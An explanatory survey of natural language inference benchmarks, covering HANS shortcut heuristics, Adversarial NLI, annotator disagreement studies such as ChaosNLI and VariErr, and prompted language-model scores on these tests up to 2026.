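| Network | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
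| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100% in the three entailed columns and 0% in the others, and all four networks came close to these scores. BERT got none of the pairs with the subject and object swapped right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better with conditionals, recognising half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" might not be true.

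HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI, but people make different mistakes on it than the networks do. Crowd workers labelled 76% of their HANS pairs correctly, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the networks succeeded on one kind and failed on the other.

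### Is the training data or the network at fault?

The heuristics work well on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs on which it is right | Pairs on which it is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions give little evidence against the lexical overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle these cases by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule everywhere else.

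The shortage of exceptions probably results from how MultiNLI's workers wrote their hypotheses. A worker who needs a false or undecided statement can easily use new words and has little reason to rearrange the ones in the premise. The SICK researchers, by contrast, deliberately rearranged words.

To test whether better data would help, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs generated from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99%. Decomposable attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, because its design ignores word order. BERT and ESIM could represent word order but had lacked training examples that showed why it mattered.

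*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) generalises this test by fine-tuning a network on a small part of a challenge set and then testing it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. If the network does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness probably lies in the network. If its score on the original test set drops, the two datasets may conflict, for example because they have different proportions of each label.

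Success after such training could also come from memorising the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some templates out of the added pairs and tested the networks on those. BERT's results varied widely:

| Template left out of training | Correct answer | MultiNLI only | With other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" → "The senator saw the actor" | not entailed | 1% | 93% |
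| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists" | not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" → "The judges saw the athlete" | entailed | 98% | 20% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | entailed | 100% | 0% |

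The first three rows suggest that BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but the last row suggests a new shortcut. None of the passive sentences in the added pairs entailed their hypotheses, so BERT apparently learned that a passive sentence never entails its hypothesis.

### Larger networks and rare exceptions

Later networks did better on HANS without added training pairs. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on MultiNLI. The HANS scores cover both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

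| Network | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, so both size and pretraining helped. But if RoBERTa-large got nearly all the entailed pairs right, its score of 77.1% means it got only a little over half of the others right.

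Tu and colleagues found that the pretrained networks had learned from the few exceptions in MultiNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise, more than McCoy and colleagues' 261 but less than 0.2% of the training set. They then removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, a few at a time. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained networks scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

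Longer training also improved BERT-base's HANS score, which kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, although its MultiNLI score levelled off after about three. Researchers who stop training when the MultiNLI score levels off may therefore stop before the network has learned the exceptions to its shortcuts. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) found that extra training on pairs that simpler models had trouble learning raised BERT's HANS accuracy but slightly lowered its MultiNLI accuracy.

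These results suggest that both the data and the network contribute to the use of shortcuts. All the networks in the table had the same few exceptions to learn from. The larger pretrained ones learned more from them, but still needed some.

The improvement was also uneven. In Chien and Kalita's tests, BERT-large correctly classified 99% of the pairs with swapped subjects and objects but none of the pairs like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author". BERT's pretraining text must have contained many sentences with "or", but fine-tuning on MultiNLI had apparently not taught the model how the word affects entailment.

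### A hundred copies of BERT

A single HANS score can mislead, because two networks with the same design and training data may rely on the shortcuts to very different degrees. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small final classifier.

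| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, not entailed: overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Copies of BERT with similar MultiNLI scores ranged from always failing on swapped subjects and objects to usually getting them right. The original HANS result for BERT, 16% on non-entailed overlap pairs, was from a single run within this wide range. The subsequence and constituent results are more reliable, since no run came near 50% on either. The variation also limits what we can conclude from Chien and Kalita's comparison of BERT-base and BERT-large, but Tu and colleagues averaged five runs per network and still found a clear benefit from size.

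According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the runs that did well on overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate "basins". A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, separated from other basins by settings with higher error. Once training has settled in one basin, small further adjustments are unlikely to move the network to the other.

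### Writing against a model

HANS tests three shortcuts that its designers anticipated. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid crowd workers to find any weaknesses they could in a trained network. Each worker received a label and a short passage to use as the premise, then wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The network immediately classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the network was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have made the mistake.

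Two other people then labelled each pair that had fooled the network, and a third broke ties. The development and test sets contain only pairs that the network got wrong and the checkers confirmed. The training set also includes pairs that the network got right.

Nie and colleagues repeated this process three times, each time against a stronger opponent:

1. In round 1, workers wrote against BERT-large trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, using passages from Wikipedia.
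2. In round 2, they wrote against several copies of RoBERTa, which had also trained on the round 1 pairs and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. A different copy could answer each time, so workers could not exploit the quirks of just one.
3. In round 3, they wrote against copies of RoBERTa that had also trained on the round 2 pairs. The passages now included news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and instructions.

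One round 2 passage describes melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat contradicts the passage, but RoBERTa answered "entailment". In a sample of 500 pairs from each round, more than half required outside facts or reasoning from additional facts. Numbers, dates and ages appeared in 38% of the round 1 pairs, but by round 3 the share had fallen by more than half.

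The networks became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the hypotheses in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3, where the passages were more varied. The average number of tries per confirmed error rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Checking ruled out about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3.

The table gives accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI's matched development set. XLNet is another pretrained transformer. Random guessing would score about 33% on each round.

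| Network | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 opponent) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa (round 2 opponent) | the same, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 opponent) | the same, round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
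| RoBERTa | all of the above, round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT | all of the above, round 3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | all of the above, round 3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

Training on the new pairs greatly improved accuracy on the new tests without lowering RoBERTa's MultiNLI score, though some of the gain may come from learning the workers' habits. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% over the three rounds but only 49.7% on pairs by workers whose writing was not in the training set. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but RoBERTa did about equally well on both sets before any training on the new data, so those workers' pairs were probably no harder. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the version that also saw the premises.

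### Items selected to fail

The lowest scores in the table depend more on how the researchers selected the pairs than on how well the networks draw inferences. BERT scored 0% on round 1 because the test contains only pairs it had got wrong. RoBERTa's 20% on round 3 also reflects this selection, since random guessing would have scored 33%.

Nie and colleagues argue that the workers had found weaknesses shared by a whole class of networks, because accuracy stayed well below chance even with several copies of RoBERTa as opponents. But the copies had the same design and pretraining, so their shared weaknesses could be specific to RoBERTa. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a wider range of networks trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance, RoBERTa-large scored markedly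 lower, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a later pretrained transformer, scored higher. So the pairs were difficult for most networks, but especially for RoBERTa, which they had been written against.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that when a test is built from pairs that an older network got wrong, a new network can outscore the older one by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the test leaves out pairs that only the new network gets wrong. The test also leaves out kinds of inference that the older network already handled well, although they are still part of the task.

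Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any network that makes mistakes would score 0% on a test made up only of those mistakes, however rare they are. The same is true of a careful person, who sometimes disagrees with the majority label. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is right for the network used to select the examples, but too strong for networks that played no part in the selection. DeBERTa's above-chance score on rounds 2 and 3 is at least some evidence of ability.

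The objection applies much less to HANS and the changed-word pairs, because their designers did not choose items according to whether a particular network failed on them. Bowman also warns that researchers often cite the failures of old networks as if current ones shared them, and that warning does apply here. ESIM scored 65.6% on the changed-word pairs, but a year later BERT-large scored 94.2%.

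Phang and colleagues also studied selecting hard pairs without human writers. They used each of 18 networks in turn to filter out the easy pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, then tested all 18 on what remained. When the strongest network was the filter, no network scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI pairs, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. The ranking of the networks changed with the choice of filter, and a network usually dropped several places when it was the filter. Stronger filters left more pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

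## Do people agree on the right label?

People agree on the label of most sentence pairs, but they split on a large minority, and asking more people does not always produce a consensus. In SNLI, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs they checked. Some of the dissenting votes are mistakes, while others come from careful readers who understand the sentences differently. A model's accuracy does not reflect this distinction, because it measures only how often the model gives the majority's label.

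### Whose inferences count?

Under the RTE-1 definition, a text entails whatever a typical reader would infer is most likely true. In 2005 Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for a more precise definition that would limit the use of world knowledge and separate entailment from implicature. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Denying an entailment does produce a contradiction, as in saying that two dogs are in a field but no animals are there.

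The best reason for keeping the two apart is that it helps explain a program's answers. If a program rejects the inference that some passengers died, it may have missed a convention of conversation, or it may have correctly applied the strict meaning of "most". With a single label, we can't tell which happened. Annotators can also appeal to written rules when they disagree.

Manning (2006) defended the judgement of ordinary readers. The talk *Robust Textual Inference* described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense that takes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, quote Manning's description of the ideal readers as "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not semanticists. The best argument for this standard is practical. Someone searching the news for fatal crashes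 wants the report that most of the passengers survived, even if a logician would not conclude from it that anyone died. Strict rules might also produce labels that only a linguist would choose.

SNLI and MultiNLI followed Manning's approach, giving untrained annotators short instructions. Typical readers can be wrong, so *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) replaces what a reader "would infer" with what a reader would be justified in inferring from the proposition the text expresses. The two standards can give different labels. On HANS, for example, linguists gave the correct answer far more often than crowd workers did. The problem is harder when careful readers disagree, because there is no typical inference for the label to record.

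### Fifty judgements per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether such splits are more than noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including RTE-2, SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person rated the hypothesis on a slider that ran from −50 (definitely false given the premise) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. They also rescaled each person's answers, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

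If disagreement is only noise, people's judgements of a sentence pair should form one bell curve around the true answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by fitting two models to the judgements, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several, and comparing how well the models predicted ten held-out judgements per pair. A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the multi-curve model gave a second curve more than a fifth of the total weight, and extra curves rarely made its predictions worse. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

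This is good evidence that the pattern of disagreement would reappear with new annotators, so adding more of them would not remove it. It is weaker evidence that people interpret the sentences in two different ways. If most people push the slider to one end and a few stop short, two bell curves will fit the answers better than one, even though everyone leans the same way.

Missing context might also explain the splits, since readers can imagine different details. To check, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Some raters saw only the original word and its replacement, some saw the two sentences, and others saw the whole paragraph followed by the hypothesis.

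| What raters saw | Variance of the judgements | Improvement from extra curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The last column gives the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the unseen judgements. More context did not reduce disagreement on either measure. In one case, raters agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral.

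Paragraphs are also more tiring to read, which could make judgements more erratic. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reply that random errors should spread the judgements out without forming a second cluster. Their argument counts against tiredness as the explanation for the increase in disagreement from words to sentences, but tiredness could explain the increase from sentences to paragraphs, where only the variance clearly rose.

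### A hundred votes

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) returned to the three usual labels and collected 100 votes per pair. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's matched development set. Nie, Zhou and Bansal chose pairs on which only three of the five original votes had matched, so ChaosNLI shows how close votes turn out when more people are asked, but not how often people disagree in general.

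The researchers used easy pairs, on which more than 95% of an earlier group had chosen the same label, to spot careless workers. They could not use disagreement for this because it was the subject of the study. Workers had to label five easy pairs correctly before they could start, and about one in ten of their later pairs was another hidden check. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

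The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but the new vote was 93 to 7 for neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new vote split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

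Chance can reverse many close votes. If 60% of people favour one label and 40% another, a random group of five will have a majority for the less popular label 32% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the headphones example, because a label with 7% support would win a majority of five votes only about 0.3% of the time. The wording of the task may have mattered in that case. SNLI's instructions described both sentences as captions of one photo, and a person wearing headphones in a photo is usually listening to something. According to Nie and colleagues' summary of the ChaosNLI instructions, annotators judged whether a statement was definitely correct given a "context", with no mention of a photo.

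### Measuring a split

Entropy measures how evenly the votes divide. If pᵢ is the share of votes for label i, then:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose 60 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is:

H = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split has the maximum, log₂ 3 (about 1.58). ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs average 0.80. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed, the average was 0.31, about the same as a two-way vote of 94 to 6.

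A network also divides its confidence among the labels, and researchers can compare its probabilities q with the votes p. An obvious measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets of numbers with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

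JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Nie and colleagues report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The examples below use natural logarithms, which fit their published distances. Two invented networks judge the pair with the 60/30/10 vote:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Distance from the votes | Correct by majority label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – |
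| Network A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.28 | yes |
| Network B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | no |

For network A, m is (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), and the two divergences from m are 0.057 and 0.095. Their average is 0.076, whose square root is 0.28. Network B is closer to the votes, but its answer is counted as wrong when measuring accuracy because it gives neutral the highest probability by a small margin.

Real networks were poor at predicting the votes. The next table gives their distances and their accuracy against both sets of labels. For the last row, Nie and colleagues collected votes from another 100 people on a sample of 200 pairs from each corpus and treated the new group's vote as a network's answer.

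| | SNLI: distance | SNLI: old labels | SNLI: new labels | MultiNLI: distance | MultiNLI: old labels | MultiNLI: new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, or the commonest label | 0.383 | 44.7% | 53.7% | 0.302 | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| BERT-base | 0.235 | 70.1% | 72.9% | 0.306 | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 74.9% | 78.7% | 0.311 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Another 100 people | 0.061 | 77.5% | 94% | 0.070 | 66% | 86% |

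On the MultiNLI pairs, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large both predicted the split of people's votes slightly less well than a program that gives every label a probability of one third. RoBERTa-large was more accurate than BERT-base but no better at predicting the split. This isn't surprising, since both had trained on examples with only one label each.

### What this does to a leaderboard

Nie and colleagues sorted the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by entropy and found that accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. The MultiNLI pairs, on which the original annotators had split, make up about 16% of the matched development set. RoBERTa-large got 32.6% of them wrong by the old labels, which lowers its accuracy on the whole set by 5.2 points. In the Adversarial NLI experiments, a RoBERTa network with the same training data scored 90.8% on the whole set,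 so these pairs probably account for more than half of its errors.

Differences between networks on such pairs can depend on which annotators' votes set the label. XLNet-large led ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, by 2.8 points when scored against the old SNLI labels, but the two tied on the new ones. Over the full development set, that lead amounts to about 0.4 points, similar to the gaps between neighbouring entries on the SNLI leaderboard.

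On the contested MultiNLI pairs, a second group of 100 people reproduced the new majority label 86% of the time, while RoBERTa-large matched it only 63.5% of the time. Many of the network's errors were therefore on pairs whose majority a new group would confirm. Nie and colleagues doubt that further gains on the low-agreement pairs are worth pursuing, because predicting the majority there is little better than guessing, but this goes too far for the contested pairs as a whole.

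### Passing the human score

Researchers usually give human accuracy on SNLI as 87.7%, and ESIM had matched it by 2017 with 87.9%. Estimates of this kind compare each annotator's own label with the gold label and average the results. The votes on SNLI show roughly where the number comes from. Of the pairs with a gold label, about 59% had five matching votes, 26% had four and 15% had three:

0.59 × 100% + 0.26 × 80% + 0.15 × 60% = 88.8%

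This is close to the 89% that Bowman and colleagues reported. The figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority, and a program can score higher without understanding the sentences any better. On a pair with a three-to-two vote, the five annotators average 60%, while a program that predicts the majority scores 100%. Unlike the annotators, a program also trains on half a million labelled examples, from which it learns what SNLI's workers tend to choose, including the habits that reveal the label even when the premise is hidden.

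People found Glockner and colleagues' changed-word pairs easier than SNLI's, but ESIM's accuracy fell by 22 points on them. The human score depends on the labels used for marking. In ChaosNLI, the majority vote of 100 people on SNLI pairs scored 77.5% against the old labels and 94% against the new ones. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than people by the old labels, but more than 20 points lower by the new ones.

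### Mistakes and different readings

The hundred votes on each pair in ChaosNLI show how people split but not why. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation by asking annotators to explain their labels and later to judge the explanations. Four annotators with training in linguistics labelled 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a sentence to justify each label, giving 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each one made sense for its label.

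Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who chose it later rejected their own explanation. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one chose contradiction, and two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, leaving only neutral.

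| Labels kept | Different labels, all pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those an author still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement on the same scale as kappa. By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 labels, or 15%, were errors. The pairs came from those on which people had already disagreed, so this rate doesn't apply to MultiNLI as a whole. Some of the rise in α was also inevitable, because discarding labels that other annotators reject increases agreement. The better evidence for legitimate variation is that an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained after annotators reviewed their own.

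The definition is also open to question, because people may drop a reasonable label when the other explanations persuade them, or keep a bad one out of stubbornness. In the preprints pair, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction that the annotator who wrote it had rejected.

A label that few people choose can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that only 35 of the 100 labels with the least support among ChaosNLI's crowd workers were errors. When they ranked the labels by how often the other three annotators had accepted the explanations, 47 of the 100 most doubtful were errors. A random 100 would have included about 15. Judgments from a few people who read the explanations therefore identified errors better than a hundred votes without explanations.

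Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr judgements using methods from survey research. If there is one true label, disagreement should come mainly from pairs that everybody finds difficult. If people have stable readings of their own, it should depend more on who wrote an explanation and who judged it. They modelled the chance that a judge accepts an explanation and estimated how much each source contributes to the variation:

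| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of author and judge | 0.23 |
| The author of the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual readings better than a single truth, but their figures are more mixed. The largest source of variation is the judge. Some annotators accept more explanations than others, which may reflect how strict they are. The combination of author and judge is the clearest sign of shared readings, but it accounts for only a tenth of the total, compared with 40% for the sentence pair. It also includes annotators judging their own explanations, which they accepted 89% of the time. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on word overlap, and that four annotators are few for such an analysis.

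They also found that the odds of a label differing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those pairs. This fits the idea that people often stand by their minority readings, although the researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the annotations. Annotators who agree on a label may also have different reasons for choosing it. LiTEx, a 2025 classification of annotators' explanations that Chew and colleagues cite, deals with this kind of variation.

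### Score the split or drop the pair?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and the ChaosNLI researchers want programs to predict the whole distribution of votes. This follows from Manning's standard, because if the task is to infer what readers infer, and readers disagree, the correct answer is the distribution of their judgements. It is also useful in practice, since a program that predicts disagreement can report that uncertainty and let whoever uses its output decide how to handle it.

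But a distribution of votes records mistakes as well as different readings. Even after screening, ChaosNLI's workers levelled off at about 92% accuracy on the easy pairs. In the invented 60/30/10 vote, all ten votes for contradiction could be mistakes, and a program would still score better for predicting them. The votes also depend on the instructions, as the example of the woman with the headphones suggests. Collecting them is expensive too. ChaosNLI paid up to $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 votes on each of 10,000 test pairs would cost as much as $50,000.

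The organisers of RTE-1 discarded about a third of their pairs as disputed or controversial. People who relabelled the rest agreed with nearly all the gold labels, so a program's wrong answer was much more likely to be a real mistake. But the test leaves out vague words, implicatures and uncertain references, which still occur in ordinary text. Removing disputed pairs also makes a test easier. By 2020, neural networks were about 90% accurate on the ChaosNLI pairs with the most agreement.

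Pairs whose label annotators agree on are better for testing whether a program can draw an inference at all, because partial credit for matching a split among annotators can hide a failure. Label distributions suit tests of whether a program can predict when readers will disagree, but they first need a check like VariErr's to remove annotation errors. Chew and colleagues similarly recommend single-label accuracy where annotators seem to be aiming at one answer, and scoring against distributions where their differences are stable.

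## What can these benchmarks still show about large language models?

The best recent language models label about 89% of MultiNLI's pairs correctly when simply asked to, roughly as often as a single annotator agrees with the gold label. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reports that eight models scored between 67% and 89% on MultiNLI and between 51% and 78% on Adversarial NLI, which crowd workers wrote to fool earlier networks. Current frontier models seem to have no published scores on SNLI or HANS, so it is unclear whether they have mastered those tests.

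### Asking instead of fine-tuning

Researchers can prompt a large language model with a premise, a hypothesis and a question such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" instead of fine-tuning it on a benchmark's labelled pairs. The prompt can include a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights.

A model that is prompted, rather than fine-tuned on a benchmark's training pairs, has less chance to learn the benchmark's clues, such as the link between "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI. But these benchmarks have been online for years, so the model's training text may include the test items, a problem known as contamination. The model may also have trained on the benchmark's training pairs or on similar tasks, and could then have learned the clues without seeing any test item.

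### Scores from 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked each model for a one-word answer and gave it no solved examples. The last row shows fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa for comparison.

| Model | MultiNLI | GLUE's RTE task | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% |
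| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |

Six of the eight models in the table beat RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI, although RoBERTa had been trained on that benchmark's training pairs. The comparison puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because in two of the three rounds workers wrote the examples to fool copies of it. The table includes no model from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dates from 2024.

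Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before it answers, has the best score on Adversarial NLI and the second worst on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on at most 400 pairs per benchmark, so its MultiNLI score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An error that small doesn't explain why it scored 17 points lower than OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model.

Some of the low MultiNLI scores come from a preference for one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the pairs, although each label is correct for only about a third. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole benchmark before picking the highest. Here is an invented example, using the logarithms of the model's probabilities:

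| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for this pair | −1.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Average over all pairs | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The uncorrected answer is neutral, but the corrected answer is entailment, because the model scores neutral highly for almost every pair.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small models on MultiNLI, and the models' best accuracies ranged from 50.4% to 80.9%. Phi-4-mini's F-measure rose from 0.51 with no examples to 0.81 with 15, but it did very badly with one to five examples, and with only one it defaulted to a single label. The best accuracies are optimistic, because Dikaios and colleagues chose the number of examples using the same pairs on which they report accuracy, yet they are still well below the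 91.1% and 92.2% of the best fine-tuned networks in the comparison.

The published SNLI scores for prompted models come from small, older models. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* tested six, which scored between 61.5% and 87.4% on samples of 600 pairs, and Ignatev and colleagues cite a score of about 90% for Mistral-7B. These results are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would score.

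### Base models in 2024

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) covered more benchmarks, but with models that are now old. It tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and three Mistral models. All six were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations.

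Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Without examples, the models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. A single example raised accuracy sharply, a few more helped, and the gains levelled off at around ten. One example can't teach a model much about inference, so the jump probably came from learning what kind of answer to give.

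When given examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the benchmarks, but none exceeded 70% on Adversarial NLI. The 2026 averages in the table include the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, so they don't show how much newer models have improved on the third round.

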